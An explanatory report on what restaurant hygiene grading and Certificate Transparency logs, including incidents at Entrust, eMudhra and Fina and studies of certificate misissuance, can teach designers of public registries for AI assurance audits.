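# Lessons from certificate transparency and restaurant hygiene grades for registries of AI assurance

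## How could a public downgrade change what a firm does?

Governments, industry bodies and private organisations run schemes that show the public how well a firm meets some standard. They put a grade in the window, issue a certificate or keep a list of approved suppliers, and they lower the mark when the firm falls short. The designers of these schemes usually want the mark to be accurate, but they also expect the prospect of a lower one to make firms behave better. Researchers have tested this in restaurants, hospitals, nursing homes and schools, with mixed results. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because several groups have proposed public registries that would show how far outsiders have checked an AI developer's safety claims.

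Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County is the simplest case of a public downgrade. A health inspector starts at 100 points and deducts points for each violation. Under the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Grading and Posting Requirements for Retail Food Facilities*, 90 points or more earn an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, and the owner must keep the card in clear view until the next routine inspection. Since 2016, inspectors have deducted three extra points when they find two or more major critical violations, according to the department's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016). A kitchen with such violations that would have kept its A with 92 points now gets 89, and the inspector replaces the A with a B. Regular customers may well notice, since only 3% of the more than 120,000 grades that the county issued from 2022 to 2024 were Bs and 96% were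 As, as LAist's *LA County health grade colors have changed* reported.

The other case, that of website certificates, is less visible. A certificate authority (CA) issues the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and each browser maker keeps a list, its root store, of the CAs that its browser accepts. In June 2024 the team that manages Chrome's list announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from the CA Entrust. The team's announcement, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024), cited more than six years of unmet commitments, along with late and incomplete incident reports. Under the final version of the plan, certificates recorded in a public log by 11 November 2024 would keep working, and Chrome would reject later ones by default.

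Both events are status downgrades, in which a rated party's standing is publicly lowered, suspended or withdrawn. The rated party is the firm or body whose standing is made public, in these cases the restaurant and Entrust. A registry is a public list of rated parties or their products, with the current status of each. Chrome's root store is in effect a registry of CAs.

Assurance is evidence from an independent assessor that a system or firm meets stated claims or standards. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the term more loosely to include checks that developers run on themselves. A registry of AI assurance would publish the results of such assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "AI assurance tracker" on which an oversight body would show each leading developer's stated policies, the regulations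 that apply to it, its incident reports, its lead auditor and the latest audit conclusions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate for one system in one use, showing its scope, conditions, expiry date and whether it has been revoked. An entry that drew on both proposals would name the developer and the version of the system, the assessor, the date and the standard, the conditions on which the result depends, and a current status such as valid, under review, suspended or withdrawn.

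A lower status in an AI assurance registry could mean different things. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit supports. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides; at the highest, which is not yet feasible, they could rule out significant deception. A drop of one level would therefore mean thinner evidence, and the company might be exactly as safe as before. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-step rating that puts the strength of the evidence and the quality of the system on one scale: the lowest step is for assessors who did not get enough access to judge, and the next is for a system that falls below baseline industry expectations. Brundage and colleagues also want live certification, which holds only while its stated conditions do. If a developer replaced the model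 version that auditors had examined, the registry would flag or lower the certificate until they had looked again, without suggesting wrongdoing. A restaurant's B grade is simpler because it means an inspector found problems.

### Three routes from a downgrade to behaviour

A downgrade may drive customers away. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho, a legal scholar at Stanford, states the theory that grades help diners choose restaurants by health risk, which gives restaurants a reason to clean up. Los Angeles County's supervisors adopted grade cards in December 1997, a month after a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage from restaurant kitchens. They wanted to put competitive pressure on dirty restaurants, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health*. For this to work, diners have to see the card, understand it, care about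 it and have somewhere else to eat. The owner then has to notice the lost trade and trace it to the card, and cleaning up has to cost less than the trade is worth. An AI registry would have particular difficulty getting its grades seen, since many people use a model inside another company's product and may not know whose model it is.

A gatekeeper, meaning a party that can close a market to a rated party, may shut the firm out, as a browser maker can do to a CA. Hardly anyone chooses a website by its CA, so a public notice about Entrust would by itself move few visitors. But *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (Google Chrome, 2026) explains that visitors to a site whose CA Chrome does not trust can see warnings and error pages. The site's owner then has to buy a certificate elsewhere, and the rejected CA loses the sale even if no visitor knows what a CA is.

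Gatekeepers can also move fast. In October 2026 a researcher proved that outsiders could recover the private keys of eight certificates that the CA eMudhra used to sign its customers' certificates. Firefox and Chrome had blocked the eight by 17 October, Apple by the 19th and Microsoft by the 20th, according to the incident page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026) reported that by 27 October Chrome was removing one of eMudhra's root certificates, on which trust in all the certificates beneath it depends.

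However, excluding the worst firm can improve the average without changing how any other firm behaves. If a browser maker removes the worst CA and the number of faulty certificates falls, the remaining CAs may not have become more careful. Restaurants have a gatekeeper too, so their owners may be responding to more than the loss of customers. Los Angeles County may close a restaurant that scores below 70 twice within twelve months, and an owner who cleans the kitchen after scoring 68 may worry more about closure than about losing diners. For AI, the most likely gatekeepers are large buyers and insurers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, so that a firm would lose its contract if its audit lapsed.

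Managers, investors and competitors may react to the publicity of a downgrade even if no customer leaves and no gatekeeper acts. A restaurant manager may find a B in the window humiliating. An investor may read a downgrade as a sign of lawsuits to come, and a rival's sales staff may bring it up with every client. The American Prospect's review of *Full Disclosure*, a book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, notes that disclosure rules inform consumers and also let citizen groups and the press publicise failures and push for improvement. Brundage and colleagues expect pressure from customers, investors and insurers to serve as a stopgap for AI auditing until formal requirements exist, but they expect that pressure to reach its limits.

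All three routes can work before any downgrade happens, because a firm may improve to avoid one. This makes a count of downgrades hard to interpret. If every firm has an A, the threat of a downgrade may have led them all to comply, or inspectors may never mark anyone down.

### Four outcomes that a study may measure

A claim that a public mark "works" can rest on any of four outcomes. A researcher would look for each outcome in different places for the three kinds of rated party above.

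| Outcome | Restaurants | Certificate authorities | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mark is published | Cards in windows | Public list of accepted CAs | Entries in a registry |
| Inspection results improve | Higher hygiene scores | Fewer certificates that break the rules | Better audit conclusions |
| Customers choose differently | Sales move towards restaurants with an A | Website owners change CA | Buyers change supplier |
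| Harm falls | Fewer people ill from restaurant food | Fewer impersonated websites | Fewer thefts, failures and cases of misuse |

Success in one row does not imply success in the next. A county can put a grade card in every restaurant window without any change in the kitchens, because diners ignore the cards or owners believe diners ignore them.

Better inspection results are stronger evidence, but they can reflect changes in how inspectors score as well as changes in kitchens. In Los Angeles the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the cards began to 83% by 2003. *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health* attributes the rise to owners' incentives but also mentions some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient. Owners can also fix the items that carry points and neglect the rest. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger for AI audits and cite Goodhart's law,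 which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and lose sight of what it was meant to capture.

Even honest scores may not change customers' choices, since a diner who sees an A nearly everywhere learns little from a kitchen's rise from 91 to 97. If customers do respond, harm may still not fall, because the violations that lower a score may be poor predictors of illness, or because firms may respond in ways that hurt someone else. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) cites a 2003 study of report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the cards lowered social welfare because of how hospitals selected patients.

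Failure in one row also does not imply failure in the rows below it. If an owner cleans the kitchen out of embarrassment, illness can fall even if no diner changes where they eat. A researcher who wants to know about harm therefore has to measure it directly. The best-known study of the Los Angeles cards, by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie in 2003, measured inspection scores, demand and hospital admissions separately and reported a gain on all three. Ho and colleagues re-examined only the admissions and concluded that the data did not support that gain.

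### How researchers separate the effect of a mark from everything else

If illness falls after a city introduces grades, that alone doesn't show that the grades worked. Better refrigeration, cleaner eggs from a farm or a mild summer that slowed bacterial growth could also have reduced illness. Many studies in this field therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

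Take two invented cities. In the first, which introduces grades, cases of food poisoning fall from 100 a year to 70. In the second, which has no grades, they fall from 100 to 85. A researcher subtracts one change from the other:

(70 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −30 + 15 = −15

Grades prevented an estimated 15 cases a year. Without the second city for comparison, the researcher would have credited them with 30. The expected count in the graded city without grades was 85 cases, so the reduction is about 18%. Real places differ in size, so economists often apply the same subtraction to the logarithms of the counts, which compares proportional changes instead of raw numbers.

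The result depends on the figure of 85, which the researcher inferred from the other city rather than observed in the graded one. This inference assumes that both cities would have followed parallel trends if neither had introduced grades. No one can check that assumption directly, but it is more believable if the two cities' trends were parallel for many years beforehand.

The formula gives the wrong answer when a shock hits only one of the cities. Suppose that 15 of the 100 original cases in the graded city came from a salmonella outbreak that ended on its own the next year, and that ordinary cases fell by 15 in both cities. The graded city then goes from 100 cases to 70 with no help from the grades, but the formula still returns −15. An outbreak can also hide a real effect. If grades prevented 15 cases, but an outbreak in the graded city added 15 in the year after they began, both cities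 would have 85 cases and the estimate would be zero.

Ho and colleagues found something close to this in Los Angeles. The original study had compared Los Angeles with California as a whole, but one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck southern California before the county began grading in January 1998. Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the method to southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit there.

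Researchers sometimes add a second comparison, using an outcome that the mark should not affect. For restaurant grades, this could be hospital admissions for digestive disorders unrelated to food. If those admissions fell by 5 more in the graded city than in the other, perhaps because a hospital closed, the researcher subtracts that change too, and the estimate shrinks from −15 to −10. This triple difference guards against anything that changes hospital admissions in general, but not against a salmonella outbreak, which raises admissions for food poisoning but not for ulcers.

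Certificate authorities (CAs) are harder to study in this way. Chrome's rules apply to every CA in its root store, so there is no untreated group for comparison. Website owners who leave a distrusted CA also become customers of its rivals, which changes the rivals too. A registry of AI assurance would have both problems, and only a handful of leading developers to compare. Researchers can still track the number of faulty certificates over time, because public logs now hold the certificates for anyone to inspect.

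## How does Certificate Transparency expose a faulty certificate?

A website sends the browser a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a public key. Only the site's owner should hold the matching private key. A CA signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser traces the signature back to a root certificate in its root store, usually through an intermediate certificate that the CA uses for everyday signing.

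A root program, the team and rules behind a root store, decides which CAs the store includes. Google Chrome's policy requires each CA to pass a complete audit at least once a year. But almost any included CA can issue a certificate for almost any name, so the whole web depends on the weakest CA. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, compares the system to a castle with 150 doors.

In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar, forged a certificate for Google's sites and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google noticed only because it used certificate pinning, which specifies in advance which certificates or keys a browser should expect from a particular site. Pinning does not scale to the whole web, and the owner of an ordinary site would have had no warning.

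Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I* recounts that three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, designed Certificate Transparency (CT) in response. They aimed to detect misissuance because preventing it is much harder. Outsiders can't directly verify who owns a name, and a CA needs some discretion, for example to help an owner who has lost their keys. Under CT, CAs publish their certificates, site owners look for ones they never requested, and browsers reject unpublished certificates. If browsers accepted them, a dishonest CA could skip publication.

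### One certificate's path into the logs

Suppose the owner of example.com asks a CA for a certificate that lasts 90 days. The CA checks that the applicant controls the name and prepares a precertificate, which contains the final certificate's information. It sends this to at least two logs, which are public lists that accept additions but no deletions. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signed and dated promise to add the entry. The CA puts the SCTs in the final certificate and gives it to the owner, who does not need to know that CT exists.

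Logs return a promise because adding the entry takes time. If a log published one new batch a day and the CA had to wait for it, an applicant would wait 12 hours on average for a certificate, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*. CAs normally issue certificates in seconds.

When a visitor opens example.com, the browser checks the CA's signature and then the SCTs. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs SCTs from two logs and a longer-lasting one needs three, and the logs must belong to at least two operators. Otherwise Chrome rejects the certificate. In December 2025 one CA began using a log that Chrome had accepted so recently that older versions of the browser might not recognise it. A customer reported an error within 20 minutes, according to the CA's public report on Bugzilla, Mozilla's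 bug tracker.

Since 15 June 2026, Chrome's root program has also required CAs to send every precertificate to at least one log before issuing the certificate, where previously it only recommended logging. DigiCert, a large CA, announced that it would log all its public certificates from 1 June, including test certificates.

A log of the original design usually has 24 hours to add an entry. Services called monitors then read the log to look for certificates that should not exist. A monitor has to download every entry, because a log can prove that an entry is present but can't prove that a search result is complete, as Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains. The search service ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search* counts 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates. Few site owners would want to handle that much data, so most of those who check rely on a service. One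 service, SSLMate, keeps a 51-terabyte copy of every log, according to the blog agwa.name.

If a hacked CA now issued a second certificate for example.com, a monitor could alert the owner within about a day. The owner would complain to the CA, which should revoke the certificate and investigate.

Exposing a faulty certificate depends on the site's owner paying attention, because only the owner can say whether they authorised it. Small sites often keep no record of the certificates they requested. According to Educated Guesswork, someone will probably notice a false certificate for a famous site, but one for a small site could easily escape notice. Even Cloudflare, which runs a monitor, overlooked unauthorised certificates for its address 1.1.1.1 that had been in the logs for months.

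Other faults are visible to anyone. SSLMate's founder used the company's database to investigate certificates relying on two DigiCert logs that Apple did not yet accept. Those certificates would not work on Apple devices, even if their owners had authorised them.

### How a hash tree makes tampering visible

An attacker or a dishonest log operator might want to remove an embarrassing entry. CT logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, so that outsiders can detect such a removal. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash, here 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same hash.

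In a log with eight certificates, C1 to C8, the operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8, then hashes each neighbouring pair together to get H12, H34, H56 and H78. Hashing those in pairs gives H1234 and H5678, and hashing these two together gives the root hash, R. (The root hash is unrelated to a CA's root certificate.) The operator signs R and publishes it.

To prove that C3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. Anyone who holds C3 can do the rest:

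1. Hash C3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with the signed R.

If the two match, C3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and it takes one hash for each level of the tree. The number of levels is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, so eight entries need three hashes and two billion need 31, which take up less than a kilobyte.

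If the operator later replaced C3, H3 would change, and so would H34, H1234 and R. Anyone who had kept the old signed R could show that the log had changed. Monitors also need to check that a growing log has only added entries. When the example log grows from eight entries to sixteen, its new root hash is the hash of the old R and the combined hash of entries 9 to 16. The operator supplies that combined hash so that a monitor can confirm that the new log contains the old one unchanged.

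A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, showing a victim one with a forged certificate and the site's owner the other. Two different signed root hashes for the same number of entries would prove the fraud, but only if someone saw both. CT's designers expected browsers to exchange root hashes, but Educated Guesswork reports no known case of a browser doing so.

Browsers do not normally ask for inclusion proofs either, because asking a log about a certificate would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. The SCT is therefore still only a promise. Chrome partly makes up for this by checking a small sample of connections against Google's own copy of the logs and reporting to Google any SCT that should be there but is missing. This can catch a dishonest log after the fact, but it relies on Google. Educated Guesswork concludes that CT in practice works much like a countersignature,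 in which log operators confirm that they have seen a certificate. Even so, a CA that wanted to hide a certificate from the public would need help from two dishonest logs, whereas DigiNotar's attackers only had to compromise DigiNotar.

### The log records, and root programs judge

A CT log accepts a forged certificate for google.com as readily as a genuine one if a recognised CA signed it. As Transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." An entry contains no grade for the CA and no information about how serious a fault is.

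Chrome's root program evaluates CAs separately, using the incident reports that it requires them to post publicly on Bugzilla, however minor the incident seems. A CA that misses a required step, such as revoking faulty certificates on time, has to file a second report about that. The program may then remove the CA's root certificate, limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts or impose some other restriction. Chrome's team weighs each case on its own facts, whereas Los Angeles restaurant inspectors deduct set numbers of points.

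Many incident reports concern small lapses. In August 2026 Let's Encrypt disclosed in *2026.08.10 CPS missing root program attestation* that it had missed the June deadline for adding a required statement to its policy document. The statement was an explicit commitment to follow Chrome's rules and those of a database that root programs share. Let's Encrypt filed the public report even though no certificate was at fault.

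The eMudhra case was far more serious. eMudhra's private keys should have been random 384-bit numbers, but eight of them were below 256, and one of those was 4. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering all eight on a laptop in less than a second. The certificates would have passed any check of their format, so a monitor reading the logs could have found the fault only by trying to guess the keys.

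But the logs did help limit the damage. No website certificate issued under those eight keys had ever appeared in them. Chrome would have rejected an unlogged forgery because it had no SCTs, and a logged one would have left a public trace. Chrome's team could therefore say that its browser had not trusted any forged certificate by default.

The logs could not show whether eMudhra deserved further trust. Root programs and members of the public questioned the company on Bugzilla about how it made and managed its keys. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would also restrict the company's remaining root certificate, because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight known keys. Chrome would use SCT dates to separate old certificates from new ones.

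Because the record is separate from the judgement, Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft can each reach their own decision from the same evidence, and outsiders can see if one of them is lenient. But a record only helps if someone acts on it. Transparency.dev compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which stop no thefts if nobody watches the footage in time. The same would be true of AI. Developers can already put signed models into public logs, but an entry would show which file a developer had released, not whether it was safe.

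### Which software insists on logging

Chrome, Safari and Firefox all require SCTs. Firefox on desktop computers has done so since version 135, according to a thread on Mozilla's dev-security-policy mailing list, and requires the same two or three SCTs as Chrome. Android 17, which began to reach phones in September 2026, extends the requirement by default to all apps, for any certificate issued under a CA on the system's own list. Privacy researchers often install their own CA on a phone to see what an app sends, and HTTP Toolkit's *Android 17 enables certificate transparency, and breaks custom CAs* (2026) reports that the change breaks the usual way of doing this.

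Chrome checks SCTs only for certificates that lead back to its default root store, so certificates from a company's private CA for internal sites are exempt. A copy of Chrome that has not received a new list of logs for 70 days also stops checking, since it might otherwise reject good certificates from logs newer than its list.

Much other software does not check whether a certificate has been logged. Helme says that tools such as curl, Python, Node, Go, Java and git by default ignore CT and do not check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. An attacker who had one of eMudhra's weak keys and could intercept a connection could have impersonated a site that distributes software. An installation script running curl would have accepted the forged certificate even if it had never appeared in a log. Such programs stay exposed until someone updates the list of CAs on each machine. CT therefore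 protects people who browse the web much better than it protects automated systems that fetch software and data.

### What happens when a log fails

Chrome publicly lists each log with a status such as qualified, usable, read-only or retired, and retirement is a downgrade for the log's operator. According to Cloudflare's summary of the main rules, each of a log's public interfaces must be available at least 99% of the time over any 90 days, and a log of the original design must add every promised entry within 24 hours. A log must also never present conflicting versions of its records. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Google's monitoring software checks these requirements in near real time and publishes availability figures daily.

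These rules are hard to meet because an operator can't repair a faulty entry without changing the root hash. In August 2023 Chrome retired a DigiCert log after a single bit flipped in one entry. That November a power failure at a data centre made Cloudflare's log miss the 24-hour limit for thousands of certificates. In March 2025 another DigiCert log began to lose entries when its database was overloaded, and Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, recommended that Chrome retire it.

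Chrome can still accept a certificate after retiring one of the logs it relied on. Suppose example.com's certificate carries SCTs from logs A and B, and Chrome retires A. The SCT from A still counts if A issued it before the retirement date, as long as B remains in good standing. If Chrome retires B as well, it will reject the certificate and the site's owner will need a new one. Requiring the logs to come from two operators makes this less likely, since one company's outage could take down several of its logs at once.

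The system still depends on a few organisations. In late 2023 Chrome accepted logs from six operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and TrustAsia. The website ctlogs.dev lists 84 active logs, many more than there are operators, because each operator splits its logs by certificate expiry date. Google has particular influence. Until April 2022, according to Google's *Chrome CT Policy Update*, Chrome required an SCT from one of Google's own logs, and Firefox now uses Chrome's list to decide which logs to recognise. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows Chrome to remove a log at any time and for any reason.

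Cost is one reason for the small number. Cloudflare describes logs that need databases of 5 to 10 terabytes and answer tens of millions of requests a day. A newer design, the static log, stores entries in fixed files that ordinary web storage can serve cheaply. The operator normally adds an entry before returning the SCT, and Chrome allows a delay of at most one minute. The SCT also includes the entry's position in the log, which makes it easier to check that the operator added the entry as promised.

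In 2025, Chrome began accepting SCTs from the new static logs, but only if the certificate also had one from an older-style log (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). By November, Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025, *Discussion*) proposed dropping the requirement for an older-style log. Chrome's policy no longer includes it.

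In August 2026, submissions to a static log rose from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. The log rejected most of them for 30 minutes, but *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026) reports that it lost none of those it had accepted and added them all within 60 seconds. DigiCert's overloaded log had permanently lost entries. A CA can send a rejected certificate to another log, so rejecting submissions is much safer than losing accepted ones.

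*Static Certificate Transparency*, by MerkleMap, a company that runs a monitor, disputes the case for the change to static logs. MerkleMap's own older-style software adds entries without delay, and static logs can't look up a certificate by its hash. The delay does depend on how an operator builds the log, but Google, Cloudflare and DigiCert have all missed deadlines or lost entries with the older design, which suggests that it is hard to run well. The missing lookup matters less to someone who holds the SCT, because the SCT gives the entry's position.

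Google plans to go further with Merkle Tree Certificates, which combine the certificate and the log in one system. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects them in production by the end of 2027. Google (2026) intends to invite operators that had a usable log in Chrome before February 2026 to help start the new system early in 2027.

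## Did certificate authorities behave better once their certificates were public?

In 2012, about one in eight new certificates broke the technical rules. By 2017, only about one in 4,400 did. CT logs developed over the same years, but so did stricter rules, automated issuance and a handful of very large CAs, any of which could account for much of the fall.

### How the share of faulty certificates fell

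Kumar, Wang and colleagues reported both figures in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018). They wrote ZLint, a program that runs 220 tests on a certificate, such as whether it uses version 3 of the format. They based the tests on RFC 5280, an internet standard, and on the Baseline Requirements for website certificates, set by the CA/Browser Forum, an association of CAs and browser makers. A certificate that breaks a mandatory rule gets an error and counts as misissued, while one that ignores a recommendation gets a warning. ZLint applies a rule only to certificates issued after the rule took effect.

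ZLint's 220 tests measure how carefully CAs follow the certificate format. They can't detect whether a CA checked that the applicant controlled the domain name, so a forged certificate for Gmail could pass all of them. Part of the team's purpose was to find out whether CAs that are careless about format are also careless in more dangerous ways.

They ran ZLint on certificates that Firefox trusted, which they had drawn from CT logs and from scans of the internet.

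| Year | Certificates | With errors | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The number of faulty certificates fell to a twelfth of its 2012 level, a real improvement. But the total number of certificates grew 44-fold, so the faulty share would have dropped from 12.4% to about 0.3% even if CAs had issued as many faulty certificates in 2017 as in 2012. The 2017 row probably stops in the summer, since the team took its main snapshot on 23 July. If so, the number of faulty certificates may have been rising again.

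Three CAs, Let's Encrypt, Comodo and cPanel, had signed 80% of the 61 million certificates that were valid on the day of the snapshot. Let's Encrypt had signed 37 million, of which 13 had errors. The error rate was 0.2% for the whole snapshot and about 1.1% without those three CAs. The overall rate was ten times the rate for certificates issued in 2017, presumably because the snapshot included older ones. GoDaddy had issued 38,000 of the faulty certificates, nearly all of them in late 2012 and early 2013 with the same required field missing. It fixed the problem in 2013, and its error rate after that was 0.1%.

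Small issuers did much worse than large ones. Kumar and colleagues grouped certificates by the organisation named in the signing certificate. Some of the resulting 618 organisations were companies and universities that sign certificates mainly for themselves. Nearly half of the organisations made errors in at least a tenth of their certificates. Eighteen made errors in every certificate, usually the same error each time. For example, all 968 certificates from Nestlé lacked a required policy statement. Ranking issuers by number of faults would therefore put GoDaddy at the bottom, while ranking them by the share of their certificates with faults would put Nestlé there.

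Among large CAs, those with more formatting errors were also more likely to have faced action from browser makers. Of the 16 organisations that had issued more than 100,000 certificates, five of the six with the highest error rates belonged to Symantec or WoSign, and browser makers had acted against both companies in 2016 and 2017. The correlation between error rate and browser action was 0.71, or 0.58 when subsidiaries were grouped with their parent company. That is suggestive, but it rests on two companies. Small CAs showed no such relationship, because many had very high error rates and browser makers had acted against almost none of them.

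Public discussion also focused on larger CAs. The team counted how often people mentioned each CA for doing something wrong in 6,069 posts on Mozilla's policy mailing list. Among the half of organisations mentioned most, the correlation between mentions and errors was 0.88, but across all organisations it was only 0.26. Many of the worst small issuers had never come up, although their certificates were as easy to look up as anyone's.

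### A mistake in the checker

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* wrongly listed some CAs as poor performers, according to its erratum. A bug in the software that ZLint used to read certificates made it miss a second address for revocation lists, which are the lists of certificates that a CA has cancelled. This inflated the error rates of D-Trust, the Spanish CA FNMT-RCM and the state of Bavaria. A separate mistake, in a test of one field's length, inflated the rates of KPN Corporate Market, Microsec, Trustis and TUBITAK.

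Before the correction, D-Trust ranked worst among CAs with more than 1,000 certificates, with errors in 99.8% of them. After the correction, it was no longer on the list. The number of organisations with errors in every certificate fell from 18 to 17. KPN Corporate Market still appears in the corrected table with errors in 55 of its 56 certificates, even though the erratum lists it among the CAs affected.

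D-Trust and Microsec had told the researchers about the problem. ZLint's code and the certificates were public, so any CA on the list could have rerun the tests and looked for the mistake. A restaurant owner who disputes an inspector's reading of a fridge's temperature can't go back and measure it again.

### Who finds the faults

Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* describes a public dashboard of 1,690 compliance incidents from Mozilla's Bugzilla, covering 2014 to 2025. Root programs found 52% of the incidents, automated outside tools such as log monitors and linters like ZLint found 14%, and the certificate authorities themselves found 9%.

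These figures add up to 75%, and the post does not account for the rest. People who read the logs by hand probably found some of the remaining quarter, since such people fit none of the three categories. In other cases, the report may not make clear who noticed the fault first.

The dashboard's makers have a stake in the result. Ryan Hurst, who writes Unmitigated Risk, is building the company behind it, Systematic Reasoning, with a friend. Its first product, ForgeIQX, helps CAs monitor their own compliance, according to Unmitigated Risk's *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal*. A finding that CAs monitor themselves badly would help sell it. But the same post gives examples that are hard to dismiss. One organisation learned from an error posted in a public issue tracker that a validation service had been broken for five years, and a flaw in another validation process went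 unnoticed for seven and a half years.

Independent researchers found a similar but less stark pattern. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, classified 379 incidents up to March 2019 and judged that the CA had disclosed 67 of them (18%) itself. Nineteen root CAs with more than three incidents each had never reported one unprompted. Both datasets omit faults that CAs catch before issuing a certificate, so they understate how much CAs find in their own systems.

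A high rate of self-reporting does not guarantee good standing either. Entrust had reported six of its eight incidents itself, tied for the highest rate in the study. Five years later, Chrome announced that it would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust.

The Observatory relies on Bugzilla and shares its limits. Unmitigated Risk acknowledges that incidents which never become public are under-represented. Anyone may file a compliance report, but Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* defines these as concerns that do not pose an imminent security risk, so some of the most serious cases may be recorded elsewhere.

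Root programs have also been following up on a smaller share of reports. In 2017, Mozilla's staff engaged with 79% of compliance reports on Bugzilla. By 2025 they engaged with 8% and Chrome's staff with 18%, while the total number of incidents had roughly doubled. Microsoft has the largest root store, with 346 roots, and Unmitigated Risk found no governance comment from it on any of the 1,690 incidents. A root program can also write to a CA privately, so silence on Bugzilla doesn't prove inaction, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

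### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how Fina, a Croatian CA, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission from February 2024 to August 2025. All twelve were in public CT logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them.

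Fina revoked the first certificate after 33 minutes and four others within five minutes of issuing them, but the rest lasted from nine days to more than three months. It revoked three on the morning of 6 November 2024, and over the following year it issued six more for the same address. Three were still valid at the start of September 2025, and the oldest had been issued in May.

Cloudflare's monitor warns customers about unexpected certificates, and the company gave three reasons for failing to protect itself:

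- Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses.
- It had not built good enough filters, and with so many names and certificates its staff could not keep up by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all of its own domains.

People outside Cloudflare noticed the certificates. Someone posted about them on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September, and over the next two days two people sent reports through Cloudflare's programme for disclosing security flaws. Staff misjudged both reports, and the company began to respond only after a report on a public mailing list on 3 September. That day Zhang (2025) posted *Incident Report* to Mozilla's policy mailing list, listing the three valid certificates and asking Fina to explain them.

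Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not trust Fina, but Microsoft's root store did, and Fina was on a European Union list of approved providers. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning. Readers of the mailing list kept searching the logs, and within about a day they had found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them.

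Fina explained that its staff had made the certificates to test its own systems and had entered the wrong address. In the company's incident report, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic blames a loosely defined testing process, internal checks that focused on customers' certificates, and insufficient training. Commenters objected that these were only the immediate causes, and asked how Fina's practice statement came to allow such test certificates while also promising to follow the Baseline Requirements. The Croatian supervisor requested a new assessment.

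The report lists the source of disclosure as "Self Reported", although Cloudflare and Microsoft had written to Fina before it filed anything. If the Observatory relied on such labels, the 9% share of incidents it credits to CAs may be too high.

Fina's auditors had missed the certificates too. Unmitigated Risk (2025) put Fina's live certificates at about 201 and the usual audit sample at roughly 3%, so an auditor might have looked at six. The post also noted that Let's Encrypt's certificates for IP addresses last about six days, while Cloudflare reported that Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 were valid for a year. Under a six-day limit, two of the three certificates still valid in September would have expired weeks before anyone reported them, and the third within hours of the first report.

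Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. To misuse one, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose device trusted Fina and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Fina said that it had kept the keys under its control and destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

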